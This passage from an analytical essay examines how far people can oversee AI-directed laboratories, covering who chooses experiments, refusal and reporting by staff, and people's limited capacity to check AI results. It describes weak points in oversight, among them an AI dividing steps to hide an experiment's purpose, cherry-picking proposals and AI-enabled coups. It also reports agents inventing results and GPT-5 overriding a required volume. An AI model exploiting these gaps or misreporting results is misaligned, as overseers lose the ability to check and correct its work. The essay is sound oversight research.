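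If the researchers did pick the five amino acids, they ruled out any discovery about the other 11. But they didn't decide which stress to pair with each amino acid, and the findings depended on those pairings. The interesting result about arginine was that it made caffeine more harmful to the yeast, and the system had chosen that pairing. The researchers' choice would have set the subject of the research without screening the experiments for anything. If a script had drawn five amino acids at random from the 16, the laboratory would have made different discoveries, but there is no obvious reason to expect worse or more dangerous ones.

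People had more influence before the list existed. They decided which databases to include, and they kept only traits that their laboratory could act on. From the list, they concentrated on one type of hypothesis, in which adding a nutrient changes how well yeast survives a chemical stress, because it was the most common.

Whoever stocked the laboratory also helped to choose one of the experiments, presumably without knowing it. After one of the formic acid experiments, a model ranked the substances inside the yeast cells that might explain resistance to the acid. The next experiment used aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had available. It partly protected the yeast, and this became one of the study's main discoveries.

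A person also assessed every final experimental plan for safety and could veto it before it went ahead. The article gives no count of the plans this review stopped, so its effect is hard to judge. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that additional AI agents could eventually take over the review by checking chemical safety databases and internal rules. That would remove the only point at which a person had to approve each plan.

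Ross King, the study's senior author, says in the university's announcement that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities" (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). This fits the study if "priorities" means its overall scope, but less well if it means choosing which of 1,933 ideas to test experimentally.

### Is it enough to set the destination?

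Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, argues that people should mostly set goals. In an interview with Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, he compares AI in science to self-driving cars, which he says crash less often than human drivers, and proposes "to elevate humans to setting destinations" while AI drives.

There is a good case for having people set the goal and letting the AI choose the experiments. People have little time, and their values matter most in choosing the goal. A scientist who spends her day approving pipetting steps has less attention left for whether the research is worth doing. Some goals also have a reliable test of success. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) concludes that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion they fixed beforehand. Mathematics often allows this. If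 a proof checker accepts the AI's proof of a theorem, it hardly matters how the AI found it.

In most experimental research, the goal doesn't settle how to pursue it or how to recognize success. "Find a treatment for this disease" leaves open which biological mechanism to target, which patients to study, what to compare the drug with and when to give up. People set the goal for FutureHouse's AI system Robin, but Robin chose the laboratory assay. A drug that might have helped patients in a way the assay didn't measure would have looked useless.

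Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, set out how much a goal leaves open. They write a conventional research task as

Q = (P, R, G, T, V),

where P is the problem, R its representation (the variables and concepts used to describe it), G the objective, T the available tools and V the evaluator that judges the answer. A person who sets only the goal supplies G and perhaps P. If R leaves out an important variable, no amount of searching will find an explanation that uses it. If V ignores a side effect, the search will not avoid that side effect except by luck. The same gap could open at an AI company where executives set the priorities but a model decides which experiments count as progress on them.

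Yang and colleagues want AI systems to make these choices themselves, and to reject or reformulate a question that turns out to be too broad or impossible to answer with the available measurements. This is often good scientific practice, but it means that a person who set the question at the start would need to notice when the system changed it.

Cong's position is more cautious than the comparison with cars suggests. He also wants people to interpret results, set constraints and govern risks, and he recommends telling the AI that any action not explicitly stated in the protocol needs human approval. That rule is useful against improvisation, but it doesn't help much if the AI wrote the protocol, because the important choices are then already in it.

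*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives people a larger role. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps a record of hypotheses and continuously reviews them against new results. People keep this choice because tests in biomedicine are slow, costly and only partly informative, so a badly chosen experiment wastes more than it would in mathematics. Still, the scientists would choose with the AI's review in front of them, which again raises the question of who wrote the list of options.

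Setting the goal is probably enough when people can easily check whether the AI has reached it and nothing harmful can happen in the process. Otherwise, setting only the goal leaves most of the choosing to the AI.

### Getting proposals from somewhere else

A laboratory can keep the AI from being the only source of proposed experiments by asking a second AI or an outside group for proposals, or by giving its scientists the right to add experiments to the list.

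Whether a second AI helps depends on its ideal point. In the earlier example, the fallback is at −4 and the first AI's ideal is +10, but now the person picks the better of two proposals. If the second AI's ideal is +6, it has no reason to propose anything below +4, so the outcome stays at +4. If its ideal is +1, it will propose +1, and she will accept. If its ideal is −6, each AI has a reason to propose something slightly closer to her ideal than the other does, and this competition should bring both proposals to her ideal, 0. A second AI that shares the first one's bias therefore adds nothing, even if it looks independent on an organisation chart. This is a serious problem if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data.

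The right to add to the list avoids that problem, but it requires someone to have a good idea. Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, argue that language models readily suggest sophisticated-sounding questions but, without human expertise, struggle to establish whether those questions are open or worth pursuing. They accept that claims about what AI can't do tend to become outdated. Experts' additions will improve the list as long as they keep this advantage, but if they lose it, people will have little reason to use the right to add.

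A person's own proposal also has to do what she expects. Suppose she aims for her ideal, 0, but doesn't fully understand the field, so her experiment is equally likely to land anywhere within a distance r of it. On average it will land r/2 away, which is closer than the AI's +4 if r is below 8. If r is above 8, she does better on average by accepting the AI's proposal, even though it is no better for her than the fallback.

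### Proposals that people cannot judge

All these remedies assume that a person can recognise a better proposal when she sees one. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies what happens when she often can't. In its main example, a proposer sees several projects and puts one forward to an approver. Each project has a value x, drawn at random with an average of 1. The proposer gets x and the approver gets 2 − x. Doing nothing gives each of them zero, so both gain from any project with x below 2. About 86% of projects are good for both, and a randomly chosen project is worth 1 to the approver on average.

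The proposer doesn't choose randomly, though. If the approver can never evaluate a proposal, he always offers the project with the highest x, which is the worst one for her. With K projects to choose from, its average value is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

Her average payoff from approving it unread is 2 minus this sum. That comes to 1 with one project, about 0.17 with three and −0.08 with four, so she should refuse when there are four or more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed person approves because the agent's favourite has a positive average value. Here the average turns negative because the proposer has more options, even though the projects themselves are no worse, and an AI may be able to generate thousands of candidates.

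Suppose now that the approver can understand one proposal in four, the proposer doesn't know which, and he has eight projects to choose from. The risk of being caught leads him to offer a project that benefits both of them about 84% of the time. She still approves only about 17% of the proposals she can't evaluate, because if she approved them all, he would cherry-pick more often and she would be worse off. Overall, only 34% of proposals are approved, and the two miss out on most of the benefit they could have had. Ali and colleagues also find that both can be worse off when the proposer gets better at finding workable projects, because the approver then has more reason to be suspicious.

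In the model, drawing a project at random from those available would raise the approver's average payoff from 0.10 to 1.03, and even the proposer's from 0.58 to 0.90. Offering a menu also helps if it includes enough of the available projects, but a short menu can make approval less likely than a single proposal would. Both remedies are harder to apply to an AI research director. Chance determines which projects exist in the model, but an AI that writes the list can fill it with versions of its favourite, and a random draw or a long menu then offers little protection.

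An endorsement could partly replace a scientist's own understanding. Lupia (1992) includes credible endorsements in a model of voters who know less about a new proposal than about the status quo. A scientist might similarly trust a specialist who understands the project and has no stake in it. If no person understands the research, the endorser would have to be another AI, and the scientist would need a reason to trust that AI.

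In Ali and colleagues' model, the most reliable improvement is for the approver to understand more proposals. Both sides gain, mainly because she approves more of the good ones, and both lose when she understands fewer. In their example, as the number of possible projects becomes very large, the share of proposals she approves falls towards the share she can evaluate. A scientist who understood one proposal in fifty would then approve about 2% of them, nearly all good for her, and refuse many others that were just as good.

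## Carrying out the experiments

A person who can't judge an experiment on paper may still have power over it if she has to carry it out. At the bench she can do things that a robot working through a queue of instructions will not do unless someone has built it to:

- Refuse: she can decline to run an experiment because of what it is for.
- Delay: she can ask about a strange step and wait for an answer before going on.
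- Notice: she can see that a solution has gone cloudy or that two tubes carry the same label.
- Report: she can tell a safety officer, a regulator or a journalist what the laboratory is doing.
- Vouch: she can confirm that the laboratory ran the experiment the AI planned, with the materials the plan named.

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that biological experiments face. A robot can complete every step and return a number from a contaminated sample. Some robots can detect certain faults and stop by themselves. At A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and a graduate student receives an alert. According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*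 (Sisson, 2026), the student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. But a mislabelled powder that pours and bakes normally might not trigger an alert.

### Vouching for what happened

Vouching for what was done may be the most important part of a person's role in carrying out an AI's experiments. When an AI plans an experiment, controls the robots and reports the outcome, the claim and the evidence for it come from the same source. If a person runs the experiment and keeps her own record of what went into each tube and what the instrument measured, other people can check the AI's report against something the AI didn't write. She doesn't need to understand the experiment's purpose. A technician who doesn't know whether a drug is promising can still say that tube 7 contained it and tube 8 didn't. Most experiments give nobody a reason to refuse, and her record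 is useful for those too.

An experiment can differ from its plan even when nobody is cheating. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but they sometimes ran for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some plates incubated for 6 hours with shaking instead. GPT-5 didn't receive the actual incubation times until the fourth of six rounds, so before then it could have mistaken an effect of incubation time for an effect of its recipe.

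AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan and run experiments on DNA, goes further by giving the system control of the whole record. In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how one agent designs the procedure, another writes the code for the instruments, and a third runs the code, validates the results and reports back to the first. If a heater is busy, the agents rewrite the code to use a different machine. This is efficient, but the same agent runs the experiment and checks the results. For one application, a test that detects particular genetic sequences, Wu and colleagues compared AutoDNA's results with a manual run on identical samples. The readings were statistically equivalent and both methods identified the same positive samples, which is better evidence than AutoDNA's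 own validation.

Instrument logs are more accurate than people, who mislabel tubes and occasionally invent data. Ginkgo's system recorded reagent lot numbers and liquid-handling errors across tens of thousands of reactions, which no technician with a notebook could have done. A person can vouch for an experiment without doing the pipetting herself, as long as she controls a record that the AI can't alter. If the AI writes the code that runs the instruments and also keeps the log, her signature adds very little assurance.

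### When a refusal stops the work

Whether a refusal stops a bad experiment depends largely on whether someone else can run it instead. Suppose that each person refuses a bad experiment with probability p = 0.3, and that n = 5 people could be involved. If any one of five laboratories will do, the experiment stops only if all five refuse:

pⁿ = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%.

If the experiment has five steps and a different, indispensable person has to do each one, a single refusal is enough:

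1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The people are equally conscientious in both cases. What differs is how easily the AI, or the organisation using it, can go around them.

The calculation assumes that the five people decide independently. If they all follow the same safety officer's advice, they will all refuse or all agree, and the chance of stopping the experiment is 30% in both arrangements. Shared advice therefore raises that chance when the people are interchangeable and lowers it when each of them is indispensable.

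It also assumes that they understand what the experiment is for. Suppose each of the five specialists has only a one in five chance of working out the purpose of her step, and never refuses unless she does. Her chance of refusing is then 6%, and the chance that at least one of the five refuses falls from 83% to 27%. Dividing a project into specialised steps makes each person indispensable, but it also makes the purpose harder to see. An AI that plans the steps could divide them in a way that hides the purpose.

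Indispensable people can also stop good research. If each of the five wrongly refuses 5% of good experiments, the laboratory loses about 23% of them. Its managers would then have a strong reason to train substitutes, and each substitute would make the original person's refusal less effective.

### Scientists who ran GPT-5's protocols

In December 2025 OpenAI described experiments in which people did little more than the bench work for an AI. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, studied molecular cloning, in this case joining two pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to take up and copy the result. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) states that the only human intervention was scientists carrying out the modified protocols and uploading the data. GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 reactions in each of five rounds, 44 in all, and the best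 results from one round went into the prompt for the next. The prompts were standardised, and people added only clarifying questions. In a separate single round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best combination produced 79 times as many verified clones as the original protocol from the same amount of DNA.

The scientists' practical limits still affected the order of the experiments. If a reaction needed custom reagents that the laboratory didn't have, it moved to a later round.

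Most of the improvement came from an odd instruction to spin the bacterial cells down, remove half the liquid, and resuspend them before adding the DNA. Scientists generally avoid this because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it, and this step alone improved efficiency more than thirtyfold. A technician who quietly "corrected" the instruction would have lost the main improvement and given GPT-5 a false result. If she had doubts, asking or openly refusing would have been much better.

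Repeating the measurements also mattered, because the first screen measured each reaction only once. When the scientists retested the top eight reactions over a wider range of DNA dilutions, many of the effects shrank, and the strongest effect that held up came from a fifth-round reaction. OpenAI suspects that one family of reactions had advanced from round to round because of lucky outliers. A robot could have done the repeats, but someone had to decide that a single measurement wasn't enough, and GPT-5's loop didn't include that step.

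The project also included something close to a literal test of replacing the scientists with a robot. Robot on Rails helped build a robot that turns a written protocol into physical actions. The robot and the scientists each compared the standard method with GPT-5's best protocol from the first round. GPT-5's version did 2.39 times as well as the standard when the scientists ran it and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. The robot was clumsier, getting only about a tenth as many colonies of bacteria, but its results would have led GPT-5 to the same conclusion about which protocol was better, so the scientists were replaceable for this comparison. However, OpenAI had deliberately chosen a harmless experiment that the scientists had no reason to refuse, so the comparison can't show how much a refusal would have mattered.

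### What people did at Ginkgo

The Ginkgo project replaced most of the bench work with machines. Its subject was cell-free protein synthesis, in which an extract from broken-open bacteria makes a protein in a tube or on a plate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced a 40% cut in cost. Over six months GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different recipes. Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was "largely limited to" preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. Their own account of the project shows people doing a good deal more:

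- They wrote all the protocols that told the instruments how to run the experiments. GPT-5 only filled in the recipes.
- After GPT-5's notebook entries criticised the variation between replicates, they reformulated several stock solutions and tested by hand whether the new ones precipitated or dispensed badly.
- They bought the additional reagents that GPT-5 asked for, where they could find a supplier.
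- They changed the DNA template and improved the preparation of the cell extract.
- They retested the best recipes by hand in 2 mL tubes.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the previous record, and both figures come from reactions in 2 mL tubes. In the small wells that the robots used for screening, the same recipe yielded roughly a tenth as much protein. The robots narrowed down thousands of recipes, but the headline claim relied on tube reactions that people handled.

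Software also checked every design for layout, permitted volumes and available reagents, and it rejected enough of them that staff had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed. Two flawed plates still got through. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume to make room for more reagents. In the other, it divided by a million when converting units, so each well contained only glucose and ribose and could not make any protein. Staff found both errors after the robots had run the plates. Someone pipetting the second plate by hand would probably have questioned a protein-making reaction that contained only sugar. But two known failures in 480 plates is a very good record, and nobody could have pipetted the whole project by hand.

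The software checked only whether the robots could run a design, not whether anyone should run it. The people loading the machines were not well placed to judge that either, because the same stock solutions went into thousands of different recipes. They could have stopped every experiment by refusing to load the solutions, but would have had trouble stopping a particular one. The staff who bought reagents could be more selective. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested never entered the project because no supplier sold them, and a buyer could likewise have kept out a dangerous ingredient by declining to order it.

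### What people did in AutoDNA

AutoDNA automates more of the planning than Ginkgo did, including the code for the instruments. According to the 2025 preprint, the entire workflow operates "without human intervention". *Nature* published a later version on 4 November 2026. In its main demonstration, the system encoded data as DNA, synthesised and stored the DNA, and read the data back without error. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese account of the work, reports that this took 11,382 equipment operations and that people restocked reagents and consumables and maintained the equipment.

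Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, lists more human tasks: building and configuring the laboratory, preparing the reagents, stepping in after a few equipment failures and interpreting some of the results. "Without human intervention" therefore fairly describes what happens between a request and most results, but not the laboratory as a whole.

A person who restocks supplies can veto experiments, but only slowly and indiscriminately. If the shelves hold two weeks of supplies, her refusal takes effect two weeks later, when a harmful experiment may already be over, and it stops harmless experiments too. Judged by the four conditions for a binding role, she has some power, very little information and poor timing.

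Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom Turner quotes from *Nature*'s news report, has the same worry: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, responded that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that people must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress. AutoDNA already tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it. This can catch a measurement scheduled before the sample is in place, but it would not stop a dangerous experiment whose code is correct. In a commentary on the paper, James Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them. This would partly make up for having no person at the bench who knows what the experiment is for.

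### Can AI advice make anyone a substitute?

A skilled technician's refusal constrains an AI less if the AI can talk an unskilled person through the same work. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance.

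Most novices failed either way, so in mid-2025 they were not adequate substitutes for trained staff. The trial is much stronger than earlier hands-on studies, which had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had the outcomes judged independently.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, however. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed one, and the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Even if a new trial found the same result, it wouldn't show whether an organisation could replace a technician who refuses with another technician or a robot, which the organisation would probably try before turning to a novice.

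### Theranos and the power to report

Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, shows what laboratory staff can do when refusing isn't enough. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes how two junior employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw the company's own device fail quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient measurements. Shultz took his concerns to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and got a scathing reply from her deputy. Both employees resigned in 2014, but Theranos had other staff and went on testing patients' blood.

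Their reports to people outside the company had far more effect. Both spoke to Carreyrou, as did a former director of the laboratory. In September 2015 Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived that month. In January 2016 the agency announced that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its device, and in July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate.

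These reports were effective partly because Cheung and Shultz had seen the measurements themselves and could describe specific failures, which inspectors could look for in the laboratory's records. The agency also had the legal right to inspect the laboratory and shut it down, and Carreyrou could check one employee's account against another's. The complaint to Holmes was based on the same facts, but she had strong reasons to ignore it.

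When staff are interchangeable, reporting a bad experiment has an advantage over refusing to run it, because one report may be enough. In the example with five laboratories, suppose everyone who would refuse a bad experiment also reports it. The chance that all five refuse remains 0.2%, but the chance that at least one reports it is 83%. If each report independently has only a 50% chance of leading a regulator to act, the chance of action is still 56%.

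Reporting is slow, though. More than two years passed between the resignations and the loss of the certificate, which would be too long for an experiment that does irreversible harm in a week. Reporting can also be expensive. When Theranos's lawyers pursued Shultz, his parents spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on his defence. Much early-stage research also has no regulator with comparable powers, so a technician in an AI-directed laboratory might have evidence as good as Cheung's but nobody to send it to who could act on it.

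### Needing many people's cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a political argument with the same structure as the calculation about indispensable people. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, the person seizing power no longer needs them. The argument applies with little change to a laboratory whose research could produce a weapon or some other large source of power.

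The number of people matters because refusal may be rare. If each person refuses with probability 0.02, five indispensable people will stop a bad project about 10% of the time, while a hundred will stop it 87% of the time. This again assumes they decide independently, and people who take orders from the same superiors often don't. Large organisations have carried out terrible projects with nearly everyone's cooperation, so 87% is probably too optimistic.

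Automation reduces the number of people who have to agree. In the example with p = 0.3, giving four of the five steps to robots cuts the chance of a refusal from 83% to 30%, and giving them all five cuts it to zero.

A developer could instead train the AI that runs a laboratory's robots to refuse dangerous experiments, just as Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups. This would be useful, but it would not replace five people. Five robots run by copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision, so if that model refuses 30% of bad experiments, the chance of stopping one is about 30%, however many robots take part. If the AI research director is another copy, the robots may share whatever fault led it to propose the experiment.

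Automation also tends to remove the best-informed people at the bench first. At Ginkgo and in AutoDNA, machines took over most of the mixing and measuring, tasks in which a person would have worked on one particular experiment. People still did the restocking and repairs, which serve every experiment at once. A laboratory could preserve some of the old check fairly easily by reserving one step of each hazardous experiment, such as adding the last ingredient, for a person who knows what the experiment is for. With p = 0.3, one such person would stop 30% of the bad experiments, and two people with separate steps would stop 51%. This assumes the laboratory couldn't ask someone else to do a refused step.

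## Interpreting the results

After an experiment, someone has to decide what the measurements mean. If an AI director analyses its own experiments, a person interpreting the results can catch a false claim only if she receives enough of the evidence, can check it without relying on the AI, and can act on her doubts.

Suppose an AI reports that a new catalyst raises the yield of a reaction by 20%. What she can discover depends on what she receives:

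- A summary: she can ask whether a 20% gain is plausible and whether the summary contradicts itself.
- The analysis code: she can see that the AI dropped three of the twelve runs as outliers.
- The raw data: she can see that those were the only runs with a fresh batch of catalyst, and that the yield fell in all three.

Raw data matter most when something unexpected happens. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and who received a Nobel Prize for the discovery 29 years later. They argue that a statistical model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the pattern. If Shechtman had received only such a model's summary, he would not have seen it.

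Her options for acting on a doubt range from weak to strong. She can add a comment, rerun the analysis with different assumptions, ask for a repeat of the experiment, refuse to sign the claim, or publish an objection. (None of these helps much if the experiment's design had already settled the answer.)

### Surgisphere: signing without the data

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. The data came from Surgisphere, an American company that claimed to hold patient records from hospitals around the world. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also published a paper based on Surgisphere's data. *Open science saves lives* notes that the company owned the data and did not share them publicly. Academics co-authored both papers. The *New England Journal* paper's authors retracted it and acknowledged that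 not all of them had had access to the raw data.

According to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, the *Lancet* study appeared on 22 May and the journal warned readers about it on 2 June. Some of its authors retracted it on 5 June because they could not complete an independent audit of the data. The same day, the investigators of RECOVERY, a clinical trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. The drug didn't help, but the *Lancet* study was no evidence of that. A reader who judged the study by whether its conclusion sounded sensible could easily have accepted it.

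Sometimes a summary is enough to raise suspicion. Surgisphere's owner, Sapan Desai, also co-authored a preprint about another drug, ivermectin. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the preprint reported that 0.7% of patients who took ivermectin died, against 18.6% of those who didn't. A 96% cut in deaths would be extraordinary, and a careful reader might doubt it immediately, but she couldn't settle the question without the patient records.

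The co-authors without access to the data provided no check on whether the records were genuine. They may even have done harm, because readers tend to assume that an academic author has checked the data. A scientist who signs an AI's report without an independent record of the experiment is in the same position.

### A-Lab: outsiders who reread the data

The dispute over A-Lab in Berkeley went differently because other chemists could see the laboratory's X-ray measurements. In November 2023, A-Lab's creators reported in *Nature* that it had made about 40 new materials in 17 days. Software had identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which records the angles at which a powder scatters X-rays.

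Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues reviewed all the claimed products and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection concerned disorder. In the predicted materials, each metal had its own fixed positions in the crystal. For about two thirds of the products, the critics thought it more likely that different metals shared the same positions at random, which would make those products known compounds. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, so software that considers only the ordered version can report a match. The critics also found that the automated fitting of patterns was not yet reliable.

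A-Lab's creators accepted that a human expert could fit the patterns better but defended their main result. The dispute has since narrowed but has not ended. The later reanalysis that Xu and colleagues recount found four of 40 reported successes inconclusive, which would leave 36. The critics counted zero, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing, since a laboratory can make its target compound even if that compound isn't new.

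Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues had the measurements, knew the chemistry, had no stake in A-Lab's success and could publish without its permission. Even so, they took months to contest what the robots had produced in 17 days. Their objection in 2024 was still early enough, because nobody was about to do anything irreversible with the new materials.

### An audit of Kosmos

The best published figures on how often an AI interprets results correctly come from a developer's own audit. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. It then runs for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and executing about 42,000 lines of code. It writes several reports in which each statement cites a paper or an analysis.

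For the audit, the developers extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists whether each was right. The experts didn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to do their own analysis or literature search. They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The percentages for each type of statement imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
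|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Kosmos was therefore weakest at interpretation, the task this human role exists to check. With only 19 statements, the true figure for interpretation could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they described as representative. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it makes claims that are too strong.

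A conclusion can go too far even when the calculations are right. In one analysis, Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely reproduced the measurements from an earlier analysis by humans. It then concluded that the brain was recycling certain molecules rather than making new ones. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it, so they couldn't rule out new production. Rerunning the code would have confirmed every number without revealing this problem, because seeing it required knowing what the instrument had measured.

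Errors also accumulate across a long report. Each of Kosmos's discovery narratives contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims per narrative will be wrong on average. If errors were independent, only about 0.3% of narratives would contain none. A person who checks three claims and finds them correct has learned little about the other 22.

A separate evaluation, *When AI Does Science* (2025), tested three of Kosmos's findings in radiation biology. One check compared the genes Kosmos picked with random sets of the same size, to see whether Kosmos's picks did any better. The evaluation judged one finding well supported, one plausible but unproven, and one false. The checks used the same datasets as Kosmos, so they could catch a bad analysis but not a fault in the data.

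### When the original authors grade an AI's paper

Peer reviewers' decisions are very noisy, which limits their use in interpreting an AI's research. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore relied on people who knew the questions much better. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the agents' work.

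One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has shifted from the expected distribution. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra compute for experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft.

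Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Many of the objections concerned interpretation. In the study of shifting data, the agent considered six approaches, dismissed them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. The reviewer called that step "a huge leap", since failing to find a signal in a few attempts is weak evidence that there isn't one.

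The agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If an AI director treats objections this way, a person who can only comment would probably have no more influence than the AI reviewer did.

The result of the replacement test depends on what replaces the human experts. They stopped both papers, which an automatic yes would have let through. A laboratory that obeyed the agents' own AI reviewer would also have stopped both, so compared with that reviewer the experts might have made no difference. But another AI reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues say that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether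 the stricter AI reviewer recognised poor research or simply rejected everything.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. The study's core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second run of the data-shift question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

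The study examined the agents' logs as well as their papers. In the logs, it found five occasions when a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five, so none reached the final drafts. The study found no sign that the agents had hidden or falsified data. A reader with only the finished papers could not have known either of these things.

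### How much can people read?

Careful grading of this kind takes days per paper. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or roughly one every two and a half hours.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool to help people oversee such a system. It maps the papers, coloured by the score an AI reviewer gave each one, and charts the most common weaknesses in the reviews. A scientist can use it to decide which papers to read. Pal and Mueller say it doesn't validate any claims. If the AI reviewer overlooks a certain kind of error, papers with that error will get good scores, and a scientist who concentrates on low or borderline scores may never open them.

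Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates the problem at a much larger scale. He assumes 10,000 AI agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10¹¹, or about 10¹² tokens a day.

Against them he sets 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁷, or about 10⁸ words a day.

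If we treat a token as a word, the 1,000 readers can read about 0.01% of the output. A single agent at this speed would keep all of them busy. This speed may be an overestimate, but at a tenth of it people could still read only 0.1%. Checking also takes much longer than reading, especially for code. Lermen projects that growth in computing power alone will widen the gap to about a million to one by 2030.

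If the principal learned about a result only by happening to read the right passage, this share would be E, the chance that the principal is informed in the model of formal and real authority. E would be 0.0001 instead of the 0.05 in the earlier example. With α = 0.2, the person's contribution beyond automatic approval, E(1 − α)B, would fall from 0.04B to 0.00008B.

That is too pessimistic in one way, because most of the output is drafts, dead ends and routine code that nobody needs to read. If the passages needed to judge whether the claims are true made up only 0.01% of it, the 1,000 people could read every one. But they would first have to find them. If the AI picks the passages, E depends on how well and how honestly it chooses.

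People could instead read passages at random, which works well for habits and badly for single mistakes. If each passage has a one in 10,000 chance of being read, readers will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once. If the same error occurs in k passages, their chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵏ,

which is 63% for 10,000 passages and 95% for 30,000. Random reading could therefore reveal that an AI regularly drops inconvenient runs, but not that it dropped one crucial run.

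Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking once the first few outputs turn out fine. His calculation estimates how much people could read, so it gives an upper limit on what they would actually read.

### Errors without bad intentions

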